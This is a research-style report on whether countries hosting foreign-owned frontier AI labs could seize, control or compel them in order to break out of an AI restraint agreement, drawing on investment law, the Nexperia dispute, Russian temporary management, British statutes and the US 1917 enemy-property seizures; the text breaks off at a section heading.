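# Seizure and Compulsion of Foreign-Owned AI Labs by the Countries That Host Them

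## The question: a foreign-owned lab in a country that has agreed to hold back

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, rarely keep all their researchers in one country. Google is based in California, but its AI division has its headquarters in London, and Microsoft has run a research lab in Beijing since 1998. Two governments have power over a lab like this. The host state, where the lab's building and staff are, can inspect it, regulate it and, as a last resort, take it over. The home state, where the parent company has its headquarters, has power over the parent and, through it, over most of what the lab works with.

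This split would matter much more if governments agreed to limit AI. Suppose a country signs a restraint agreement, under which some states forgo or limit the development of the most capable AI systems. It has no frontier programme of its own and promises not to start one, but a foreign firm in its capital employs several hundred people who know how to train such systems. Could the government take over the lab, order it to cooperate, or keep the staff and put them to work on a national project, and so have within months the programme it promised not to start?

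No restraint agreement is in force, so no government has broken one by seizing or compelling a foreign-owned lab. Any answer has to rest on proposals, existing law, what states have done with other foreign property and other countries' scientists, and technical facts about where an AI lab's capability is located.

### What the host state would have promised

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that is detailed enough to show what a host state would be agreeing to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the treaty text and commentary. They envision a coalition led by the United States and China, but say the political will for it does not exist.

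Their main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each state would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP on its territory, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Developers had already exceeded the higher limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

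The draft also covers research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same number of operations. States would prohibit work that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. A domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and foreign inspectors could interview people who used to do the restricted work and check where they work now. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few such people, and they estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

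These duties depend on territory and jurisdiction, whoever the owner is, so they cover foreign-owned labs. The host state has to stop forbidden training and research by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Scher and colleagues discuss a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips remotely in a third, and they word the draft so that every state involved is responsible for its part. A host state therefore could not excuse a lab because its computers are abroad.

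Under rules that strict, the lab would stay open only for permitted work such as medical diagnosis, though its staff would keep the knowledge they already had. A looser agreement that bound the host state's own projects but not foreign companies might let the lab keep working with its parent's frontier models. The host state would be tempted to seize the lab under either agreement, but probably more so under the looser one, because the staff's knowledge would stay current and they would still have access to the parent's systems.

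### Breakout

Breakout is a state's move from keeping such an agreement to building the forbidden capability, openly or in secret. The term is familiar from nuclear arms control, where one example comes very close to the problem here. It comes from an expert group advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) covers the group's work on fuel facilities that several countries would own and staff together. Its example of breakout is a host country "expelling multinational staff", withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and "operating the multilateral facility without international control".

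Much of this also applies if the facility is an AI lab instead of a nuclear plant. There is still a foreign owner on the premises, a treaty the host could leave and a facility it could keep. The difference is that a host that expels the foreign staff from an enrichment plant still has the enrichment equipment, whereas a host that expelled an AI lab's foreign researchers might lose most of what it wanted.

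Scher and colleagues define breakout more narrowly, as an attempt to create superintelligence "before anyone else can stop them". Their emphasis on speed is a useful correction. A host state with enough money and chips could perhaps eventually build a programme from nothing, so seizing a lab matters for breakout only if the time it saves outweighs the warning it gives everyone else.

### What a lab consists of

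"Taking over a lab" is a vague phrase until one says what is in the lab. It comes down to four things.

- **People:** the researchers and engineers, with their contracts, families and passports.
- **Tacit knowledge:** skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. An engineer who has watched many large training runs go wrong may recognise the early signs of a bad one without being able to write down a rule for it.
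- **Files:** the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, plus the code and the data. Whoever holds the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model.
- **Access to computing power:** chips in the building, or an account on chips somewhere else.

A government gets hold of a lab's weights, computing power and staff in different ways. Weights can be copied quickly and perfectly, so a host that obtains them once has them for good, but the parent company can keep them off the lab's machines in the first place. Chips in the building stay there, while an account on a distant cluster is useful only until the parent closes it. The host can stop staff from leaving the country, but it can't make them work well, and it gets their tacit knowledge only if they cooperate. Some of that knowledge is spread across a team, so a host that keeps half the staff may end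 up with less than half the skill.

### Two labs that exist

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain division in 2023. The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* puts its staff at about 6,000 in 2025 across all sites, which include research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Google has since opened a large new building at King's Cross, and *The new Square Mile*, a newsletter on the opening, describes the lab as central to Google's strategy.

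In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the British government should buy DeepMind out of Google and make it independent again. Davies's *A Lost Decade?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, quotes him and shows the appeal of the idea. Britain had 7.2 percent of the citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, but only 1.9 percent without DeepMind. Davies also notes that DeepMind gave access to computing power as a reason for selling to Google, and that Britain had only 1.4 percent of the world's computing capacity. A government that took the lab would gain a great deal of scientific talent but would still have to find the computing power.

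According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site that draws on the accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, other companies in the Alphabet group (Google's parent) employ the workforce and charged the British company £1.01 billion in staff costs for 2024. FutureSearch is a secondary source, so this would need checking against the accounts. If it is right, a state that seized the shares of DeepMind Technologies would own a company that employs no researchers.

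Microsoft's Beijing lab shows how a parent company behaves when it no longer fully trusts a lab's location. Microsoft (1998) announced the lab with five employees and a plan to grow to 100. Its successor, Microsoft Research Asia, now lists labs and staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (New York Times, 2024) reports that in autumn 2023 Microsoft kept its researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was then the state of the art. Microsoft also restricted their work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. If the Chinese government had seized the lab that autumn, it would have found many capable people but, if the Times's sources were right, no team there with access to GPT-4.

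Those people are harder to move than files. A Reuters investigation from August 2026, published in Business Standard as *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window*, found that Microsoft considered closing the lab but decided to relocate some of its top talent instead. In 2024 it offered 1,000 of its leading engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries, and about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left instead for Chinese universities and technology firms, where they could do high-level research and stay near their families. The numbers come from unnamed sources, and the 1,000 were not all from the research lab. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered transfers but gave no details. Still, most of the engineers reportedly stayed by choice, without a government order.

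Neither China nor Britain is a perfect example. China has strong AI companies of its own and needs a foreign lab much less than most states would, while Britain is a close ally of the home state. The other parties to a restraint agreement would worry about a country where a foreign lab holds a large share of the frontier expertise. The smaller offices in places like Singapore, Canada and Switzerland are closer to that case.

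### The routes open to a host state

Seizure means a state taking ownership or control of a company or its property. In an expropriation, the state takes ownership, and the expropriation is called nationalization when the state takes a whole company or industry. Under temporary control, the state or a court directs the company while the owner keeps title. A state at war can also seize property because it belongs to an enemy, under rules that don't apply in peacetime.

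A government may prefer compulsion to seizure. Compulsion is a legal order requiring a company or person to hand over, do or conceal something, without a change of ownership. It appeals to a state planning a breakout because it can be kept secret. A public seizure gives the parent company a strong reason to cancel the lab's accounts the same day. If a local manager obeys a secret order without telling headquarters, the accounts may keep working and files may keep arriving.

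The host state can also target the staff themselves. An exit ban is an official order that stops a named person from leaving the country, though it does not guarantee that the person will put effort into the work. With co-option, local managers or staff come to serve the host state without a formal order, because of money, patriotism, career prospects or an informal request from an official. Co-option is the hardest of these methods to see from outside, and it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary hiring. For example, the engineers who left Microsoft for Chinese firms took their skills with them legally.

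Finally, a state can move the specialists to a place it controls completely, as the Soviet Union did with German scientists and engineers after 1945. In this case the specialists are already on the host's territory, so the host would move them from the company's office to a closed government site.

### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company runs a lab with 400 researchers in a host state that has signed a restraint agreement. The building holds 2,000 H100-class chips. The company keeps its main computing cluster and the weights of its best models in its home state, and the researchers reach both by remote login.

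The numbers are invented but not arbitrary. Scher and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited on well-known models: 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3, 470 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 559 authors for Meta's Llama 3. By that measure, 400 people is enough to build a serious model. But the comparison makes the lab look more capable than it is, because the credited people had whole companies behind them and the people who matter most may be a small minority. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people in the entire field with a giant budget of computing power. The 400 people in the test case might include a handful of them, or none.

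The 2,000 chips are a small holding by industry standards. They would cost about $60 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, around $500,000 for 16 H100s. But they would make up a cluster 125 times the largest that could go unmonitored under Scher and colleagues' draft, so inspectors would know about the chips long before anyone seized them. A host state that wanted to use the chips for a forbidden training run would have to shut the inspectors out or deceive them.

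The scenario depends most on the assumption that the weights and the main cluster are outside the host state. This fits what Microsoft reportedly did with GPT-4, and a careful parent company would do the same once a restraint agreement made seizure conceivable. The assumption could still fail in practice, because a team may have copied a model to local machines to speed up its experiments, or an engineer's laptop may hold the training code. The nationality of the staff also matters. If most of the 400 are citizens of the host state with homes and parents there, the government can wait for many of them to stay by choice, as most of Microsoft's engineers did. If most are foreigners on work visas, they could leave within a day unless the state stops them.

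### Where a precedent can mislead

Much of the history of states taking skilled people from abroad concerns a defeated enemy. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, also called Operation Paperclip, the secret American programme that employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But those engineers came from an occupied country in ruins, with no government able to protest on their behalf and few employers able to make a better offer. The researchers in the test case have an employer who would pay to get them out, rival firms ready to hire them, and in many cases a home government that can respond with sanctions or a chip embargo. High pay may therefore fail badly as a way to control them, even though it worked on the German engineers.

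Cases about factories are also misleading because a government that takes over a factory gets the production line, the stock and a workforce that can keep doing the same job under a new manager. In the test case, the closest equivalent to a production line is the main cluster, which is in another country and can be used only through a login that the owner controls. Although a court ruling that a state was entitled to take a foreign-owned plant is good evidence about the law, it is therefore weak evidence of what the state would gain from an AI lab. The most informative cases are the peacetime ones, in which the owner's government was intact and able to retaliate.

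## Taking the company: expropriation and temporary control in peacetime

Every state has some legal power to take over a company on its territory, and international law allows it to use that power against a foreign owner under certain conditions. A state that ignores those conditions owes more money. Whether this would deter a government that wanted an AI lab depends on how much it would owe, when it would have to pay, and what the owner's government could do in the meantime.

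### What a state owes a foreign owner

Under customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, a state may expropriate foreign property if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate against the owner, follows a fair legal procedure and pays compensation. Governments have argued mostly about compensation. In 1938 Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, told Mexico that it owed "prompt, adequate and effective" payment for American-owned land. A 1962 resolution of the UN General Assembly called only for "appropriate" compensation, which left poorer states more room to pay less. Most investment treaties use Hull's formula or something close to it, and usually define "adequate" as the market value just before the taking.

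An early case shows that these rules cover know-how as well as buildings. In 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in a region it had just gained from Germany. One German company owned the plant, and another ran it under a contract that covered the use of the operator's patents, licences and experience. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1926 that by taking the factory Poland had also taken the operator's contractual rights. In 1928 it added that a state which takes property unlawfully must, as far as possible, undo the consequences. The parties later settled, and Poland kept the factory.

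Investment treaties let the company enforce these rules itself. More than 2,000 bilateral treaties are in force, and most allow an investor from one state to bring a claim against the other before a panel of arbitrators, without going through its own government or the host's courts. The company must first give notice and wait out a negotiating period, often six months. Each side then typically names one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a third. If the panel sits under the World Bank's arbitration convention, every member state must enforce any sum awarded as if it were a final judgment of its own courts.

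American AI companies lack this protection in most of the countries with labs mentioned so far. The United States has no investment treaty of this kind with Britain, China, France, Germany, Switzerland or Japan, and American investors lost their general right to bring new claims against Canada in 2023. Singapore is the main exception, because its trade agreement with the United States includes investor arbitration. A company could hold its lab through a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty, but it would have to set that up before a dispute was foreseeable. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the American government to take up its claim.

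### When control counts as a taking

Temporary control can require compensation if it amounts to indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps title but is deprived of most of the use or value of its property. A host state might prefer temporary control to outright expropriation partly because it appears to require no compensation.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981, heard a case that resembles a lab takeover. Tippetts, an American engineering firm, owned half of a partnership working on Tehran's new airport. In 1979 the Iranian government appointed a temporary manager, and Tippetts eventually lost all say in the business. The tribunal ruled in 1984 that a government's assumption of control does not automatically amount to a taking, but does when the owner has lost the fundamental rights of ownership and the loss is "not merely ephemeral". On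 that test, state management of an AI lab would probably be an expropriation if it lasted two years, but not if it lasted a month.

Regulation is harder to challenge than outright seizure. Under the model investment treaty that the United States published in 2012, arbitrators weigh a measure's economic impact, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare, such as safety rules, amount to indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. A restraint agreement that banned frontier training would most likely count as such a rule, even if it made a lab nearly worthless. A host state that wanted to cheat could therefore do so cheaply by shutting the lab to comply with the agreement, waiting for the company to dismiss its researchers, and hiring them for a secret project. It would be hard to say what the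 state had taken, because the researchers were never the company's property.

### Would the law prevent a seizure?

A government that takes foreign property without paying may find its commercial assets frozen abroad, and other investors will notice. Countries that host foreign labs tend to be rich and open, so they have a lot of investment to lose. It is reasonable to think these risks are often enough to deter an ordinary government with ordinary aims from expropriating a lab.

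A breakout is different, mainly because arbitration is slow. Arbitrators rarely stop a seizure while it is happening. The American model treaty bars them from suspending the measure in dispute, and it lets a state that loses pay damages instead of returning the property. Payment can take decades. Former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state broke up, began arbitration in 2005 and won about $50 billion in 2014. Dutch courts rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, but Russia has not paid. A government that expects to gain a decisive technology within a year or two will not worry much about an award it might face ten years later. If it is already breaking a security treaty, it may also be willing to break a commercial treaty.

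Many treaties also excuse measures that protect a state's essential security. The American model treaty covers whatever a state "considers necessary" for this purpose, which leaves arbitrators little to review beyond good faith. Outcomes under older wording have varied. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas, saying that it needed the radio spectrum for its armed forces, among other uses. In 2016 one panel accepted the security defence for the 60 percent of the spectrum it thought India needed for military purposes. Another panel rejected the defence in 2017, when it heard Deutsche Telekom's claim about the same cancellation under a different treaty. A state that seized an AI lab would very likely say that AI was essential to its security, and it would have a better argument than India did.

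So the law would raise the cost of a seizure but not prevent it. Retaliation by the home state would be more likely to deter the host, and the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia is the best recent evidence of what such retaliation looks like.

### Nexperia: the Dutch intervention

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips in enormous numbers, mostly for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and grew out of Philips's semiconductor business. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. In this report's terms, the Netherlands was the host state and China the home state.

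The Dutch government had been worried for some time. Its talks with Nexperia began in 2023, according to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS. The talks led to agreements to protect Nexperia's know-how and intellectual property, which the ministry later said the company was not honouring. The United States added to the pressure. In December 2024 it put Wingtech on its Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology unless they get a licence, and it was preparing to extend the restriction to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang Xuezheng to get an exemption, according to the law firm Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

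On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It lets ministers give orders to the owners of goods to keep those goods available in an emergency. Karremans froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staffing for a year. The order covered Nexperia and 30 of its entities worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), though ordinary production could continue.

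He said that the chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a Chinese company of his own. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found no criteria in the Act for using such wide powers, and no explanation of the power to reverse decisions. A government that wants to control a lab may therefore be able to use an old, vague statute without passing a new one, at least until a court reviews it.

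The next day, in a separate case, other directors of Nexperia asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies, to investigate how the company was run. By 7 October the court had suspended Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a temporary director and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech complained that the judges had made their first decisions in a single day without hearing its side, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The government denied any part in the court case, and the judges later said that the minister's order had not influenced their decision. Wingtech's suspicion of a link is understandable given the timing, but CMS reports that the directors had been considering a petition before the minister acted.

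Within two weeks of the Dutch order, China blocked exports of finished products from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* dates the block to 4 October, and Taylor Wessing to 14 October. The block disrupted supply because about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, as a Chinese executive of the company said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

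Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October. China agreed to allow exports of the chips, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November. On 19 November, after fifty days, Karremans suspended the Dutch order, calling China's steps a show of goodwill in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). He did not revoke it, and the court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech still could not run the company.

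### Nexperia: one company becomes two

Before the dispute, Nexperia sent wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, from its European factories to Dongguan, where workers cut them up and packaged the chips. The Chinese unit said headquarters had stopped sending wafers, while headquarters said the unit was ignoring its instructions.

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia, which had badly disrupted production. The judges found that the shares had not been expropriated, because Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owned them and had lost its majority of votes only for the duration of the case. By December 2026 that loss had lasted fourteen months.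 Arbitrators who applied the Tippetts test would consider its duration as well as who held title.

In May Wingtech announced a lawsuit in a Chinese court, using a 2021 law that lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out another state's "discriminatory restrictive measures". It sought 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia and three of its executives. It also wanted them to get the Dutch measures lifted or hand over Nexperia's operating companies for nothing. No executive can make a Dutch court drop a case, so this was in effect a demand for the company. Orrick thinks the suit was probably meant to push Nexperia into negotiating.

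The Chinese court, in Dongguan, could act on anything in China. In August 2026 it froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its daily business. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026) reports that on 2 November the same court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, and set a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for each day of disobedience.

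In Amsterdam, meanwhile, Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech disclosed that the Dutch court's appointees had suggested splitting Nexperia, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese business and outside investors taking control of the rest, which Wingtech rejected as expropriation. The appointees denied trying to expropriate Wingtech or currently preparing to divide Nexperia, though they had permission to ask investors about buying a stake.

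In its next ruling, on 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw, within seven days, its demands in Dongguan for an end to the Dutch investigation or a free transfer of shares. It also barred Wingtech from using the Dongguan order to stop Nexperia from selling assets or looking for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) gives the penalties from Wingtech's filing as €5 million per violation or per day for most of the duties, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but here it only relays the company's position.

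Nexperia's separation from its Chinese subsidiaries extended to its accounts. In October 2026 the company said that the subsidiaries had given no substantive response to its requests for financial data. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed all five from its accounts with effect from 1 October 2025, the day after the Dutch order. The rest of the business stayed profitable before the one-off losses. Wingtech was hit harder, with revenue down 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and a net loss of 623 million yuan.

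### What the Dutch could reach

Each state gained control of what was on its own territory and very little else. A Dutch court could suspend a director, transfer the votes attached to Dutch shares and appoint new managers, who kept the headquarters and the operations in Europe and Southeast Asia. The Dutch orders formally covered the group's entities worldwide, but they did not give those managers control of the plant in Dongguan. China could keep the plant and freeze the shares in Chinese subsidiaries, but it couldn't restore Wingtech's control of the headquarters in Nijmegen.

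In the test case, the host state would get the building, the chips in it and the researchers who stayed. The main cluster and the best weights would be out of its reach, as the Dongguan plant was for the Dutch. China needed an export ban to cut off the Dutch side, but the lab's parent could cut off the seized lab in minutes by closing some accounts.

The lab would be a worse prize than Nexperia for two reasons. First, the Dutch wanted to keep know-how and production in Europe, so losing the Chinese plants was expensive but did not defeat the purpose. A state attempting a breakout needs the part of the lab that is abroad. Second, both halves of Nexperia could look for replacements, because its products use mature technology. Headquarters added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned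 China Daily, reports a claim by the head of the Chinese unit that it went from the wafer cut-off to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under eleven months. Even if that is true, a country under a chip embargo could not replace a frontier training cluster in the same way.

Chinese retaliation led the minister to suspend his order, but the court's measures stayed in place because the government could not offer to reverse a judge's decision. A host state that gained control of a company through its courts could therefore truthfully say that it had no power to return control. But it would need a pretext in company law, and probably local directors willing to bring the case.

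### Russia's temporary managers

Russia has used temporary control more openly, though European governments acted first after the invasion of Ukraine. Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Germany and Poland took over gas companies linked to Gazprom, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In April 2023 President Putin signed a decree that let the state property agency manage assets belonging to owners from "unfriendly" countries. The agency exercises the owner's powers except the power to sell, and the owner keeps title. Putin could add companies to the list of those under control, or remove them, by another decree.

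Putin first placed the Russian businesses of Fortum, a Finnish energy company, and Uniper, a German one, under temporary management. In July 2023 he added those of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg, even though both were already arranging to sell. New managers with political connections took over. Carlsberg ended the licences that allowed its Russian subsidiary, Baltika, to make its international brands, and later that year Russian authorities detained two Baltika executives. Danone and Carlsberg both sold to Russian buyers in 2024, after Putin had lifted the temporary management. In 2025 he returned the Russian business of Ariston, an Italian maker of heaters, to its owner.

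The factories kept running after these takeovers, and brewing continued even when the licence for a foreign brand was cancelled. A lab that depends on its parent's computing cluster could be stopped if the parent cut off access. Russia had also already lost most of its trade with the owners' countries, so it had less to lose from further retaliation than a host state that still traded normally.

### Britain and a lab bought in 2014

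Britain, which hosts Google DeepMind, regulates foreign ownership mainly through the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act allows ministers to review deals that give someone control over a company or a sensitive asset, and to block or reverse them. AI is one of the 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government in advance.

The Act does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, because ministers can review only transactions that took place on or after 12 November 2020. That includes some deals made before the Act took effect. Nexperia bought the rest of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip plant, in July 2021, six months before the Act took effect. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the plant, and Nexperia later sold it to an American company.

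A more recent transaction might bring DeepMind within the Act. Transfers inside a corporate group can qualify, as can transfers of code or other intellectual property. If Google moved shares in a British company or some of DeepMind's technology to a different subsidiary, ministers might be able to review that step. But an order has to address the security risk from the transaction under review. It might reverse or restrict the transfer, but using it to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind would be hard to justify. The older merger rules in the Enterprise Act 2002 don't help either, because the deadline for intervening in a completed deal is normally four months.

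The UK's emergency powers are poorly suited to taking over an AI lab in peacetime. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, but only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to national security. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. No government has used these powers. Wanting a national AI programme is not an emergency of this kind, although a government might claim that a rival's programme is.

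Parliament has the real power because it can pass a law for a single company. In February 2008, it took three days to pass the law under which the government nationalized Northern Rock, a failing mortgage bank. The law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and he set compensation at zero. Shareholders challenged this in the European Court of Human Rights and lost.

A closer precedent is British Steel, which belonged to the Chinese company Jingye. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament held a special sitting and passed a law in one day to keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. The law let ministers direct how the company used its assets, and let officials enter the site and take over if the company refused. Jingye kept ownership, so a stable democracy took temporary control of a foreign-owned plant in peacetime. The law covers only steel, but Parliament could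 pass a similar one for AI labs without any new constitutional principle.

A bill to nationalise DeepMind would be harder to draft than one for a steel company, because it is not clear what to take. If FutureSearch is right about who employs DeepMind's staff, Parliament would have to name other Alphabet companies as well as DeepMind Technologies. Even then, under existing British rules, an employee who objects to moving to a new owner does not move, and the contract ends. Nor may a court order an employee to work. Ministers can use patented inventions for government purposes without the owner's consent, subject to payment, but a patent does not contain weights or training code. Parliament could also change the employment rules, but the bill would then closely resemble conscription of scientists.

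Google would have limited legal protection against these measures. It has no American investment treaty to rely on, so it would turn to the British courts and the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Lithgow* (1986), a case about nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that reforms in the public interest may justify paying less than full market value. It also held that foreign owners can invoke the general principles of international law, which may entitle Google to more compensation than a British owner would get.

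Other hosts have comparable tools. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 allows the government to control or appropriate property during an international emergency, meaning one that involves another country and arises from intimidation, coercion or the use of force. A declaration of emergency lasts 60 days unless the government extends it with Parliament's approval. Singapore's Significant Investments Review Act, which took effect in 2024, lets the government designate companies as critical to national security and, in some circumstances, put a manager in charge of them. The first list of designated companies included local arms of Shell and ExxonMobil but no AI lab. Adding one would be an early public sign that Singapore's government was considering control.

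## Seizing enemy property in wartime

A foreign company's claim to its property is weakest when its home state and the host state are at war. Enemy property is property in one warring state that belongs to the other state, or to people and companies the law treats as part of it. A state that takes a foreign factory in peacetime owes the owner compensation, but in wartime many states have taken enemy property and paid nothing. They argued that the owner could otherwise use the property, or the income from it, to help the other side.

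War does not by itself give the host state title to enemy property. In 1814, in a case about British-owned timber, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that officials could not confiscate such property on American soil just because war had been declared. Congress had to authorise it, so the owner's position depended on the statute. The American statute of 1917 is the most useful here because the United States applied it to German chemical firms, which had something in common with an AI lab's parent. They had large research departments, American subsidiaries and much more skill than their American rivals. Economists and historians have since studied what the United States gained.

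### From custody to confiscation

Before the First World War, German firms had nearly ninety percent of the market for synthetic dyes and drugs, according to the historian Kathryn Steen's *Creating a Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry in the United States, 1914-1930*. The British blockade cut off American buyers in 1915, and prices soared. On 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the war, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act. It provided for an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy property, and President Wilson appointed A. Mitchell Palmer, a former congressman. The Act also let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this would help the war effort.

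At first the Custodian had only the powers of a trustee, so he could manage enemy property but sell it only to protect it or prevent waste. On 28 March 1918 Congress let him sell it as if he owned it. On 4 November, a week before the armistice, Congress extended the seizures to all enemy-owned patents. Temporary control had become confiscation in thirteen months. Most of the sales took place after the fighting ended.

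By February 1919 Palmer had set up 27,274 trusts holding more than $500 million in property, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012). His agents took Bayer's factory in Rensselaer, New York, and the German patents for all of Bayer's products (*The Colors of War*, The Saturday Evening Post, 2026). In 1919 Palmer wrote in The Saturday Evening Post that the dye patents mattered to national security. Dye chemistry is close to the chemistry of explosives and poison gas, so a government that called AI a dual-use technology today would be reasoning in much the same way.

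### The sale to the Chemical Foundation

Palmer did not want to auction the patents to the highest bidder, so under his direction officials and chemical manufacturers designed a private company, the Chemical Foundation, to hold them. They incorporated it in Delaware in February 1919. The Foundation had to license the patents to American firms nonexclusively and on equal terms. Francis Garvan, Palmer's successor as Custodian, signed the patents over to the Foundation while he was also its president.

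The Foundation paid $271,850 in total, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). Moser and Voena report that in 1921 it held 4,764 patents, 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights. That comes to at most about $57 a patent, assuming the trademarks and copyrights were worth nothing. The Foundation later collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, although it charged less than the market rate.

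A later administration thought the deal was scandalous and sued the Foundation to get the patents back, alleging that manufacturers had conspired to buy them at nominal prices and had deceived the President and the Custodian. The government lost in the trial court, on appeal and in the Supreme Court.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

The first challenges contested the seizures themselves. In *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), an American citizen sued to stop the Custodian from selling 14,900 shares in the Botany Worsted Mills, an American textile company. The Custodian had seized the shares as the property of a German firm. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act was "strictly a war measure" and that officials could seize property without first proving to a judge that it belonged to an enemy. An owner who was not an enemy could sue afterwards to get it back. A month earlier, in *Central Union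 Trust Co. v. Garvan* (1921), the Court had likewise accepted that Congress could provide for immediate seizure in wartime and leave the question of ownership until later.

In the Chemical Foundation case, the justices assumed that the patents had been sold for far less than they were worth, and that the prices would have been too low if the owners had not been enemies, but they still found the sale lawful. "There is no constitutional prohibition against confiscation of enemy properties," Justice Butler wrote for the Court. At least under American law as it then stood, a host state at war could therefore seize an enemy-owned lab before settling any dispute over it, and possibly pay nothing.

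The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 did not make a company an enemy just because Germans owned most of its shares. In *Behn, Meyer & Co., Ltd. v. Miller* (1925), the Supreme Court let a company with mostly German shareholders recover the proceeds of its seized property because it had its legal home in a British colony and had never done business in an enemy country. Under the 1917 rules, a German owner might therefore have been able to protect American assets by holding them through a subsidiary in a friendly or neutral country.

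### General Aniline and Film

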